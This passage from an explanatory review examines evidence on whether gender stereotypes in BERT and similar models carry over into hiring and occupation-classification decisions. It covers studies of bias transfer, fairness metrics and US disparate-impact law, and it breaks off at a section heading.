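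Chien and Danks point out that an effect too small to matter to one woman could still prevent many job applications when repeated across many women. This doesn't require effects to build up in any one person, but it does require the average effect to be greater than zero. For familiar stereotypes, the evidence shows small effects or none.

Both arguments also depend on a widely used model repeating the same skew wherever developers use it. But most developers fine-tune BERT on their own data rather than use it unchanged, so two products built on BERT could show their users different stereotypes, or one might show hardly any.

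## How BERT's associations can enter decisions about people

If a company uses BERT to sort job applications, even a stereotype that nobody sees can affect the result. How it does so depends partly on how the developer built BERT into the program.

| Use of BERT | What goes in | Where gender can act | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed embeddings | A text, which BERT turns into numbers for a separate classifier | The classifier can use any gender information in the numbers | A category, such as an occupation |
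| Fine-tuned classifier | A text | Associations can survive from pre-training, or the task data can add new ones | A category or a score |
| Ranking | A job advert and many CVs | The advert and the CVs can both carry gender information | An ordered list |
| Grading | Text written by another system | The same sentence can score differently with "he" and "she" | A score that developers use to compare systems |

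### Fixed embeddings and the pronoun test

Kurita and colleagues tested fixed embeddings on the task of identifying whom a pronoun refers to. Software that reads CVs or references may need to do this. If it can't connect "she led the project" to a candidate, the candidate gets no credit for the project.

Each passage came from Wikipedia and contained an ambiguous pronoun and two names. A small neural network used BERT's embeddings of the pronoun and the names to decide whether the pronoun referred to the first person, the second or neither.

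The training data contained 1,000 male and 1,000 female pronouns, of which 103 male and 98 female pronouns referred to neither person. The network gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). Kurita and colleagues attribute the difference to BERT because the training data was balanced.

That explanation is plausible, but the data was balanced only in the number of male and female examples. Wikipedia articles describe women and men differently, so the passages with female pronouns may have been harder. Swapping "he" and "she" within the same passages would have been a better test. The gap of 2.4 percentage points is also a difference between average probabilities. It doesn't measure how many more mistakes the network made about women, because a small change in probability alters the answer only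 when two options are almost tied.

They also checked whether the network had more trouble with female pronouns in passages about stereotypically male topics. They sorted the vocabulary into 20 topics and used their log probability bias score to measure how strongly BERT associated each passage's topics with men. The correlation between this measure and the probability that a female pronoun referred to nobody was 0.207.

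The paper's introduction describes the two as "highly correlated", which is too strong. A correlation of 0.207 means that the topic's lean accounts for about 4% of the variation in how the passages rank. With 1,000 female pronouns, even a relationship this weak can easily pass a significance test. The correlation does still connect a measure of BERT's stereotypes to the results of a task.

Kurita and colleagues warn about using BERT to filter CVs. Their evidence is that BERT associates most well-paid jobs and technology skills with "he", but they didn't test a filter.

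### Fine-tuned classifiers

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, tested whether gender affects how models judge if a film review is positive, a task where it should be irrelevant. They fine-tuned seven models, including both sizes of BERT and RoBERTa, on reviews from IMDB. Each fine-tuned model scores a review between 0 (most negative) and 1 (most positive).

To test the classifiers, they made two versions of each review, one in which all the gendered words on a list were male and one in which they were all female. The bias for a review is:

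bias = score of the male version − score of the female version

They repeated this with three word lists, ranging from five pairs of pronouns to 341 pairs of words. They also varied the training reviews by leaving the gendered words alone, deleting them or balancing them. The bias was statistically significant in 57 of the 63 combinations of model, word list and training data, favouring the male versions in 41 and the female versions in 16.

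The biases were tiny, though. The average absolute difference between the two versions ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0172, and was 0.0056 for the smaller BERT trained on unaltered reviews and tested with the longest word list. Jentzsch and Turan acknowledge that the large number of reviews probably helped such small differences reach statistical significance.

A recommendation system might show people a film less often because of the gender of its characters or performers. If a website ranked 1,000 films by scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.005 in a film's score would move it about five places. That could matter near the top of the list but would rarely matter elsewhere.

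It's also unclear how this bias relates to stereotypes. A classifier that rates reviews more positively when they contain male words doesn't necessarily link men to particular jobs or traits, and more than a quarter of the significant results were in the opposite direction. Still, the experiment shows that gender can affect a fine-tuned model's output in a task that isn't about gender. Jentzsch and Turan attribute the bias more to pre-training than to the film reviews.

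### Ranking by similarity

A tool that matches people to jobs may not use categories at all. In one common design, BERT turns a job advert and each CV into separate lists of numbers, and the program ranks the CVs by their cosine similarity to the advert:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for programming experience and one for gender, with positive numbers on the male side. The model links programming with men, so an advert for a programmer is at (3, 1). A man's CV is at (3, 1) and an equally experienced woman's is at (3, −1). His similarity to the advert is 1, and hers is 0.8. Even a man with less experience, at (2, 1), scores 0.99 and ranks above her.

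If the model didn't link programming with men, the advert would be at (3, 0). The man and woman with equal experience would both score 0.95, and the less experienced man would drop to 0.89. The CVs would still reveal the applicants' gender, but this would no longer put the woman at a disadvantage. In this example, she loses out only because the model links the advert with men. Ranking is therefore one of the more direct ways for an occupational stereotype to affect someone's chances.

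Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and gender may affect the similarity score so little that it rarely changes the ranking. But a small difference in score can have a large effect on an applicant. If a recruiter reads only the first 20 CVs, a slightly lower score can move someone from 20th place to 21st, and the recruiter won't read their CV.

In another design, a developer fine-tunes BERT to read the job advert and one CV together and produce a single score for how well they match. If the training data comes from recruiters' past choices, the model can also learn the recruiters' prejudices, so a biased ranking wouldn't prove that BERT's original stereotypes were responsible.

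The example with two numbers shows how a stereotype could change a ranking, but not how often it does. To find that out, a developer could swap the names and pronouns in real CVs and count how many applicants move in or out of the top 20.

### Grading other systems' text

Developers also use encoder models to grade text that other systems have written. The encoder scores the text for something like quality or tone, sometimes with a reference answer as a second input. The developer might use the scores to choose between two chatbots or to select training data. If "she is an engineer" scored lower than "he is an engineer", the developer could choose the chatbot that writes about fewer female engineers.

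Any effect on a job applicant would be indirect, because the chosen chatbot would still have to influence a decision about her. A more immediate problem is that a biased sentiment classifier can distort research on bias. Jentzsch and Turan mention work by Huang and colleagues that uses such a classifier to measure bias in text-writing systems. If the classifier rates sentences about men more positively, some of the measured bias may come from the classifier rather than from the systems being tested.

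Differences as small as those for film reviews would matter only if the systems being compared were almost tied. Researchers can check for larger differences by giving the grader pairs of texts that differ only in gender.

### A formal model of stereotyping

Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, worked out mathematically how stereotyped data could lead to unequal decisions. They treat stereotyping as a distortion between people's actual characteristics and the data a program receives about them.

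In their simplest version, the data makes every member of a group look more like an "exemplar", one member who stands for the whole group:

observed = (1 − α) × actual + α × exemplar

The number α measures the strength of the stereotyping. If α is 0, the data is accurate, and if α is 1, everyone in the group looks identical to the exemplar in the data. The data about people outside the group stays accurate.

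For example, suppose a woman's programming skill is 8 out of 10, the exemplar for women is at 4, and α is 0.5. She appears in the data as a 6. A man with a skill of 7 still appears as a 7, so a program that picks the higher number picks him. The program's rule is reasonable, but the data it uses is wrong about her. (An exemplar with a high score would have the opposite effect and make members of the group look better than they are.)

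Another version, which they take from Bordalo and colleagues, exaggerates whatever distinguishes one group from another. It multiplies the share of the group with a characteristic by a power of how much more common that characteristic is inside the group than outside it:

perceived share ∝ actual share × (share in the group / share outside it)^ρ

Here ρ measures the strength of the stereotyping, and the results are scaled to add up to one. If 20% of women and 10% of men work in care, and ρ is 2, the perceived share of women who work in care is 56%, so a real but modest difference makes it seem that most women work in care.

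Abbasi and colleagues then show how these distortions affect standard prediction methods. Naive Bayes assigns a category by combining the probabilities of separate features, so exaggerating one probability can change the category. Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, and the distortion changes the weights. Because the same weights apply to everyone, this can also affect predictions about people outside the stereotyped group.

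This makes the step from representational harm to allocational harm much clearer, but only for data distorted in these particular ways. The model isn't about BERT, and BERT's embeddings don't necessarily shift representations of women towards one example while leaving those of men unchanged.

The simplest distortion can be reversed. As long as α is below 1, more skilled women still have higher numbers than less skilled women, so a program with enough accurate examples, and enough information to tell who is in the group, could learn to correct for the distortion. Fine-tuning might therefore undo some of the harm if the examples are fair, or add to it if they aren't.

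### Sorting biographies by occupation

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied a task much closer to hiring: predicting people's occupations from their online biographies. They collected 397,340 biographies in English, covering 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence of each, which stated the occupation (such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse"), and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest. Recruiters face a similar problem when they look through people's websites for candidates.

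None of these classifiers used BERT. One used only a list of the words in a biography, and another averaged older, fixed word embeddings. The third was a recurrent neural network, which processes text word by word.

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured bias with the true positive rate gap. For surgeons, it is:

gap = P(classified as surgeon | female surgeon) − P(classified as surgeon | male surgeon)

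The word-list classifier recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised.

The problem extended beyond surgeons. The fewer women an occupation had, the worse the classifiers tended to be at recognising them compared with men, and they were similarly bad at recognising men in occupations dominated by women. The correlation between the gender gap in recognition and the share of women in the occupation ranged from 0.82 to 0.86 across the three classifiers.

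De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the effect of stated gender by deleting first names and swapping pronouns such as "he" and "she", leaving the rest of each biography unchanged. The predicted occupation changed for 4.6% to 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier. Some of these changes were stereotypical. For example, the word-list classifier labelled some female rappers correctly only after the swap to male pronouns. It had originally labelled 14.7% of these women as models. The 4.6% to 12.2% range includes changes in both directions, so it doesn't show how many women were worse off.

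Removing names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies made the gaps smaller and left accuracy roughly the same. But large gaps remained in some occupations, and the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women was still between 0.71 and 0.74. Other words in the biographies still revealed people's gender. Separate classifiers predicted it correctly from the edited text 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the most useful clues included "women", "husband" and "mother".

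De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to an orchestra that auditions musicians behind a curtain but lets the judges hear their shoes. The comparison illustrates the clues about gender better than it explains the gaps in the classifier's performance between women and men. The paper acknowledges that women and men in the same occupation may have different specialisms or describe their work differently. A classifier could therefore do worse on women's biographies without using gender itself. Whatever the reason, a woman whose occupation it fails to recognise could still lose an opportunity.

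These results are strong evidence that occupation classifiers can treat women and men unequally, but they also make it harder to attribute unequal treatment to BERT. If classifiers that don't use BERT have large gaps, a gap in one that does could come from the biographies it was fine-tuned on. De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't test ranking, although they note that fairness in ranking is particularly relevant to recruitment.

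### A filter with unequal error rates

In a hypothetical hiring process with rates like those for surgeons, a filter receives applications from 1,000 qualified people, 15% of them women. It recognises 70% of the men and 54% of the women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 850 | 150 |
| Applicants the filter passes | 595 | 81 |
| Rate | 70% | 54% |

Women now make up about 12% of those who pass the filter. If it had recognised women at the same rate as men, 105 women would have passed instead of 81, so the gap keeps 24 qualified women out of the next round.

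American regulators have long used the "four-fifths rule" as a rule of thumb for differences like this. A selection rate below 80% of the rate for the most successful group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). In this example, the ratio is 0.54 / 0.70, or about 77%, which is below the threshold.

However, the rule compares selection rates among all applicants, while the true positive rate covers only the qualified ones. The two rates are the same here because everyone who applied was qualified. Suppose that 850 unqualified men and 50 unqualified women also apply, and that the filter wrongly passes 10% of each group. It now passes 680 of 1,700 men (40%) and 86 of 200 women (43%). The filter satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though qualified women are as disadvantaged as before. An employer who checks only selection rates could miss the problem.

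The damage could also grow over time. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated repeated rounds in which the people a classifier recognised became the next pool of candidates, and the imbalance grew with each round. In the invented example, a second round at the same rates would reduce women's share of the qualified candidates from 12% to about 9.5%.

That assumes the filter makes new mistakes each time. If two companies use the same filter on the same CVs, women's share of the remaining candidates won't fall any further the second time, but both companies will reject the same 69 qualified women.

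### Hiring filters and American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination in the United States, including "disparate impact", which means that a hiring practice can be illegal because of its unequal results even if nobody intended them. This matters for BERT because a company could use a biased filter without knowing it. Once a plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, the employer has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity (National Law Review, *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda*, 2026).

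The four-fifths rule is less secure than the statute. It belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has used to interpret Title VII. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the federal government, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation, including these guidelines, is unconstitutional. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't have the force of law, so employers can still be liable for disparate impact.

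The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's published timetable projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but such dates often slip. Withdrawing the guidelines wouldn't change Title VII, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring cases.

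Women who suspect that a hiring filter is biased can expect less help from the federal government. The EEOC has decided to stop investigating cases based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected and warned about biases in AI hiring tools. But the National Law Review notes that a growing number of states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools.

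The June opinion would also make these cases harder to win if courts adopted its reasoning. According to the Justice Department's summary, a plaintiff must show that the practice directly caused the unequal outcomes and identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer with less inequality. Removing names and pronouns may be one such alternative, since it reduced the gaps in the biography experiment with little effect on accuracy. But a rejected applicant would need access to the company's filter, or at least its results, to show that the same change would work there.

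A plaintiff wouldn't have to prove that BERT's pre-training caused the disparity, because the practice in question is the employer's use of the filter. A court could therefore find that using a BERT-based tool was discriminatory without deciding whether stereotypes in BERT caused the disparity.

### What a real case would have to show

The experiments above didn't follow anyone through an actual job application. The biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected described real people, but none of those people got or lost a job because of the classifiers' labels.

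To show that BERT's gender associations had disadvantaged real applicants, an investigator would first have to establish that the employer's tool used BERT and that equally qualified women did worse. They would then have to rule out other causes, such as biased fine-tuning data or a recruiter who ignored the tool's recommendations. The investigator could start by running the same applications through the tool with the gender changed, then repeating the test with a different pre-trained model fine-tuned on the same data.

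Amazon abandoned its hiring tool, which often comes up in discussions of biased recruitment software, before Google released BERT, so the tool is not an example of BERT's associations influencing hiring decisions.

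## Tests of whether pre-training bias carries over to decisions

If a hiring tool built on BERT treats women worse than men, the cause could be BERT's pre-training, the developer's fine-tuning data, or both. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the claim that stereotypes learned in pre-training carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. Hugging Face assumes something like this when it warns that BERT's bias will affect every fine-tuned version.

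Steed and colleagues point out in their talk slides that if the hypothesis is true, one biased model can make many products biased, but fixing that model once could prevent the harm in all of them. If it is false, a company could download a "debiased" BERT, fine-tune it, and end up with a tool as unfair as before.

### A strong and a weak version

The strong version of the carry-over hypothesis holds that particular stereotypes pass from the pre-trained model into the fine-tuned classifier. If BERT associates surgeons with men, an occupation classifier built on it should miss female surgeons more often than male ones, and weakening the association should narrow that gap in error rates. Bias in the pre-trained model should also predict such gaps better than the fine-tuning data does.

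The weak version is that the pre-trained model mostly determines the harm, through whatever mechanism. If so, a different pre-trained model would produce quite different gaps, even if no measured stereotype explained the difference. "Mostly" is still a bold claim, and someone could reject both versions while believing that pre-training makes some difference, a view that is much harder to refute.

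### Two bodies of text with the same stereotypes

One test is to measure BERT's stereotype and the classifier's gap for each occupation, then check whether the two are correlated. Steed and colleagues did this for 28 occupations and found a correlation of 0.43 (p = 0.022).

This correlation fits the hypothesis, but it could also arise without any transfer. The books and web pages used in pre-training and the biographies used in fine-tuning come from much the same society, and in both, most surgeons are men. A classifier that learned everything from the biographies would still have gaps that roughly match the pre-trained model's stereotypes.

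To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the pre-trained model, keep the fine-tuning data the same, and see whether the gaps change.

### Changing the model before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected. They sorted the biographies into two groups by pronoun and removed the pronouns from the text, so the classifier had to rely on other words. For each occupation, they divided the true positive rate for "she" biographies by the rate for "he" biographies. A ratio below 1 means the classifier misses women in that occupation more often than men.

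They measured intrinsic bias with the log probability bias score, reversed so that a positive number means a link with "she". They then tried four kinds of intervention:

- They skipped pre-training and started fine-tuning from random weights.
- They added random noise to RoBERTa's input embeddings.
- They weakened the gender direction in the embeddings with a debiasing method, at up to 50 times its standard strength.
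- They balanced the fine-tuning data by removing biographies of whichever gender was more common in each occupation.

The table compares each altered model with the original. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pattern across occupations stayed exactly the same.

| Intervention | Correlation with original stereotypes | Correlation with original gaps |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | −0.08 | 0.93 |
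| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Debiasing, 50 times standard strength | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Balanced fine-tuning data | – | 0.94 |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. A model trained only on the biographies started with none of RoBERTa's stereotypes, but after fine-tuning its gaps followed almost the same pattern as RoBERTa's. It was less accurate overall, at 80.4% compared with 86.3%.

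The results for the two kinds of noise were also the opposite of what the strong version predicts. Uniform noise left the stereotypes mostly intact but changed the gaps the most, while Gaussian noise scrambled the stereotypes but hardly changed the gaps.

Debiasing made the stereotypes smaller, but their pattern across occupations remained (0.87), so some bias could still have transferred to the classifier. This makes the debiasing result weaker evidence than it seems. Even so, the finished classifier improved strikingly little, and male surgeons' biographies were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons' to be recognised.

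De-Arteaga and colleagues' word-list classifier, which had no pre-training, had the same ratio for surgeons. The match may be partly coincidence, because the two teams prepared their data differently, but it fits the result for the model without pre-training.

A correlation measures the pattern of the gaps but not their size. If every gap shrank by half (on the logarithmic scale used here), the correlation would still be 1. But Steed and colleagues also plotted the gaps and found that their overall distribution changed very little.

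### Comparing stereotypes with the fine-tuning data

Steed and colleagues also used regression to estimate how much of the variation in the gaps goes with RoBERTa's stereotypes and how much with the fine-tuning data. Their equation, slightly simplified, is:

log(ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × stereotype score + β₂ × share of "she" biographies + adjustments

The ratio is the women's true positive rate divided by the men's. The share is the proportion of an occupation's biographies that use "she". The adjustments account for differences between test sentences and between versions of the model. Under the strong version of the hypothesis, β₁ is positive and larger than β₂.

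For the unmodified RoBERTa, the stereotype score alone had a coefficient of 0.043 and explained about 3% of the variation. Adding the share of "she" biographies raised the explained variation to 50% and changed the coefficient on the stereotype score to −0.068. Among occupations with similar shares of women in the data, a stronger link with "she" therefore went with slightly worse recognition of women. The original positive relationship seems to have come from the overlap between RoBERTa's stereotypes and the gender make-up of the biographies.

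Across all the pre-trained versions, β₂ was 0.633, so a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of "she" biographies multiplies the predicted ratio by e^0.0633, an increase of about 6.5%. Debiasing cut the model's link between nurses and "she" by 0.3, a cut that corresponds to an increase of only 0.5% in the predicted ratio.

The negative sign on the stereotype score shouldn't be taken too seriously. The regression for the unmodified model has 140 rows, one for each combination of 28 occupations and five test sentences, but each occupation's gap is the same in all five of its rows. Treating 28 gaps as 140 independent observations makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The safer conclusion is that the stereotype score adds little once the share of women is known.

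Fine-tuning may also have overwritten the stereotypes inside the model. Steed and colleagues measured RoBERTa's pronoun associations again after fine-tuning and found that the new associations depended heavily on the share of "she" biographies and had no detectable relationship with the original ones.

### Why balancing the data didn't help either

If the fine-tuning data explains the gaps, changing that data should change them, but when Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of "she" and "he" biographies in each occupation, the gaps kept almost the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.94. The regression describes differences between occupations and evidently doesn't predict the effect of deleting biographies.

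Steed and colleagues suggest that the share of women is only a rough indicator of what is wrong with the data. Deleting some men's biographies changes the ratio of men to women, but not how the remaining biographies are written. If female surgeons tend to describe their work differently from male surgeons, they still do so in the balanced data.

Another possibility is that pre-training and the biographies can each produce the gaps alone. If so, the gaps would remain after removing either one, and it would be a mistake to conclude that neither contributes. In Steed and colleagues' other task, flagging toxic comments, the original pattern of errors disappeared only when they skipped pre-training and also deleted mentions of the groups concerned from the fine-tuning data.

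The main results for biographies don't include a comparable combination, and it isn't clear that one exists, because balancing the numbers may not have removed the other source of bias. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis and somewhat weaker evidence against the weak one, but pre-training could still contribute to the gaps.

The results also come from one model, one language and a classification task, and Steed and colleagues warn that they may not hold elsewhere. Their data covers only people described as "he" or "she".

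### Measures that don't match the task

Other researchers had already found that intrinsic bias is a poor predictor of extrinsic bias. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made older, fixed word embeddings more and less biased, fed them into hundreds of models, and checked whether the gaps changed too.

The study measured intrinsic bias with the cosine test, using its word lists for careers and family, maths and the arts, and science and the arts. One task was to decide whom a pronoun refers to in pairs of sentences such as "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming" and the same sentence with "he". A biased model makes more mistakes when the pronoun goes against the stereotype for the job. The other task was to detect hate speech in English and Spanish.

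Pre-training bias and bias in decisions had no reliable relationship across tasks and languages. The clearest positive result was a moderate correlation on the pronoun task with word2vec embeddings, but it disappeared with fastText, which builds word embeddings partly from fragments of words. On one measure for English hate speech, the correlation was positive with one method of altering the embeddings and negative with the other, so the combined results showed no correlation.

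But the cosine test and the pronoun task measured slightly different stereotypes. One of the word lists was about maths and the arts, while the pronoun task was about jobs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with word lists taken from the tasks.

| Task | Correlation with original word lists | Correlation with matched word lists |
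|---|---|---|
| Whom a pronoun refers to | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech about women and men | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

This is some of the best evidence that intrinsic bias can carry over. Katô and Miyao altered the links between gender and jobs, so a stereotype that happens to appear in both sets of text can't easily explain the correlation on the pronoun task. However, the models that did the tasks couldn't adjust the embeddings, as fine-tuning would have done. Intrinsic bias also didn't explain the whole gap on the pronoun task. When the embeddings scored zero on the cosine test, the gap was still about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

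The researchers could not fully explain why matching the words didn't help with hate speech. They suggest that a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful, so a classifier has to judge the whole tweet, while the cosine test compares only single words. If so, intrinsic bias may predict gaps best in tasks that depend directly on the link between two words.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with extrinsic bias when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. When calculated on a different dataset, the intrinsic measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in extrinsic bias. A strong correlation on shared data may therefore reflect the data as much as the model.

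### Comparing one model with another

A developer choosing between BERT and RoBERTa might want to know whether the model with less intrinsic bias will produce a fairer product. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) examined this question by comparing the intrinsic scores of 19 models, including these two, with their results on detecting toxic comments, detecting hate speech and generating text.

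For gender, StereoSet scores had a correlation of −0.32 with stereotypes in the text that the models generated, and −0.21 with a measure of whether that text portrayed women and men favorably. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and a useful predictor should have produced positive correlations.

Mismatched measures were part of the problem here too. The cosine test originally compared pleasant words with unpleasant ones, and for gender its results had a correlation of 0.21 with toxicity in the generated text. Using toxic words instead raised the correlation to 0.91. But for detecting toxic comments the correlation was still only 0.04, so matching the words did not work for every task.

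The comparison was also small. Only 12 of the 19 models were suitable for the text-generation tests, and with 12 models even a correlation of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. Cao and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume a fairer pre-trained model will lead to a fairer product. That seems right, though failing to find a relationship among 12 models is much weaker evidence than changing one model and finding that the gaps don't change.

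Delobelle and colleagues made a comparison closer to hiring by fine-tuning five BERT-type models on the occupation biographies. Some versions of the cosine test correlated strongly with the resulting gaps, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. With only five models, this is at most a hint that some intrinsic measures may be more useful than others.

The problem also occurs outside text. *From Global to Local* (2025) studied CLIP, a model that links images with text, and found that when a pre-trained model performed better on one gender, it didn't consistently lead to better captioning for that gender.

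### Debiasing that survived fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reported a more hopeful result in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one labelled dataset while training it to prevent a second classifier from detecting gender. They then discarded the part that made the predictions, fine-tuned the rest on new data without debiasing, and measured the gaps.

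In one experiment, they split the occupation biographies in half and used one half for each stage. These are the average gaps between women and men in the final classifier:

| Training | Gap |
|---|---|
| Second half only | 13.83 |
| First half without debiasing, then second half | 12.59 |
| First half with debiasing, then second half | 11.99 |
| Second half only, with debiasing | 9.61 |

Debiasing in the earlier stage carried over, but two thirds of the improvement came from the extra round of training itself. Debiasing accounted for the remaining third, or 0.6, which is about as large as the variation between runs. Debiasing during the final round worked much better.

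They also tested whether debiasing on the biographies would help with the pronoun task. The F1 gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 9.27 points with the debiased model and 10.54 with an ordinary model trained on the same biographies. But a model never trained on the biographies had a smaller gap than either, at 8.04. The paper's case that mitigation carries over rests more on its results for hate speech and dialect than on those for gender.

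These findings don't really contradict those of Steed and colleagues. Jin and colleagues added a stage of fine-tuning on labelled examples, rather than only editing the associations left over from pre-training, and Steed and colleagues regard such methods as more promising than editing embeddings.

There is similar evidence for newer models. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) found that reducing intrinsic gender bias in large language models was associated with fairer results in many settings. However, it did not establish that larger reductions in bias reliably produce larger improvements in fairness.

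### Models that follow written instructions

Chatbots and similar systems often skip task-specific fine-tuning. A user writes an instruction, called a prompt, and the model's parameters stay the same. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier research on fine-tuned models may have led people to think pre-training bias hardly matters, and that this conclusion would be dangerous for prompted models.

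One study tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on sentences with a pronoun and two occupations. It measured how much more often a model chose an occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female, both when the model continued the text and when it answered a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the results from the two tasks was at least 0.94 for every model.

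Using one measure at both stages avoids the mismatches that affected earlier studies, but it also makes a high correlation easier to get. The same model, with the same parameters, evaluated the same kind of sentence in two formats. This is closer to testing whether the model's answers are consistent than to testing whether its bias affects its decisions. Sivakumar and colleagues state that they make no causal claim.

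Average bias could fall even when the correlation was very high. In the largest Llama model, it fell from 22% when the model continued text to 10% when it answered the question, although the pattern across occupations barely changed. Instructions that reversed the stereotypes, such as a statement that all the people in a typically female job are men, produced a negative correlation of −0.62 in the smaller Llama model.

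Their most relevant result for BERT concerns instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. Occupational biases before and after instruction tuning had a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. So fine-tuning doesn't always overwrite stereotypes, even when it greatly changes a model's behaviour.

### Surnames and matched applications

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) examined actual selection decisions by prompted models, though it was about social class, not gender. Eight models received Chilean surnames that are common either among the country's elite or in general, and had to divide 100 points between possible backgrounds, such as different types of school. Seven gave the elite surnames significantly more points for high-status backgrounds, and the difference reached 62 points for Gemini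 3.6 Flash.

The same models then scored invented candidates for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with different surnames but identical evidence. For Gemini, the elite surname changed the average score by 0.01 points. Five of the models, including Gemini, had effects small enough to count as practically zero under a preset threshold of a tenth of a standard deviation. The results for the other three were less clear, but none showed a consistent advantage for elite surnames.

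Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.201. This correlation is not very informative, and the near-zero effects on decisions are the stronger result. With eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and if surnames hardly affect any decisions, there is little effect for the associations to predict.

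The surname was fairly easy to ignore in this setting because every candidate came with four kinds of relevant evidence. Removing the explicit weights for that evidence didn't produce a significant effect either. But real applications are often vaguer, and a stereotype may matter more when there is less evidence. The effect of gender could also differ from that of class.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that prompted language models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. If those models also associate well-paid jobs with men, as BERT does, someone who measured only that stereotype would expect them to discriminate against women rather than men.

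*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) located a direction in several models' internal representations that corresponds to expertise. Shifting the representations along this direction changed the models' hiring decisions. The signals that influenced hiring differed between demographic groups even where the decisions didn't directly show a difference. This is causal evidence that representations can affect decisions, but because the direction represents expertise, it doesn't show that a link between a job and "he" has the same effect.

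### How much the task data can overwrite

These studies disagree partly because their measures are mismatched and partly because they test different tasks. Working out whom "she" refers to depends directly on the link between a pronoun and a job, so a stereotype about jobs can easily change the answer. A biography or application contains many other clues, so the stereotype may have less effect.

The amount of relevant training after pre-training probably matters as well. As a rough illustration, suppose that pre-training counts as much as k examples from the task, and that the developer then fine-tunes on n real examples:

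final association = (k × pre-trained association + n × association in the task data) / (k + n)

Let the pre-trained model lean towards men by 40 points and the task data by 10, and let k be 1,000.

| Fine-tuning examples | Final lean towards men |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 points |
| 1,000 | 25 points |
| 300,000 | 10.1 points |

The formula fits the results quite well, although neural networks don't really average in this way and the value of k is invented. When Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on roughly 300,000 biographies, its original stereotypes hardly mattered. A prompted model gets no fine-tuning for the task, and its stereotypes stayed almost the same. Instruction tuning uses a lot of data, but probably very little of it contradicts what the model has learned about gender and jobs, so n is small for this purpose.

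If this explanation is right, pre-training should matter more when a company fine-tunes BERT on a few hundred CVs than it did in the biography experiment. Steed and colleagues didn't test such a small dataset, so their result may understate the risk in many real uses.

Evidence that fine-tuning can overwrite stereotypes may be least reassuring for a tool that ranks CVs with BERT's fixed embeddings, because those embeddings are never fine-tuned. In the closest parallel, Katô and Miyao found that bias in the embeddings carried over to a pronoun task. However, they used an older kind of embedding. When Kurita and colleagues used fixed BERT embeddings for a similar task, they found only a weak correlation between BERT's stereotypes and the results.

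## What happens when gender is removed from the model

If a hiring tool treats women worse because its model carries information about gender, deleting that information should make its decisions more equal. Removing it therefore tests whether it causes the unequal treatment, and may also be a remedy. The two main methods are retraining the model on text with the genders swapped and deleting gender information from the embeddings.

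### Retraining on swapped text

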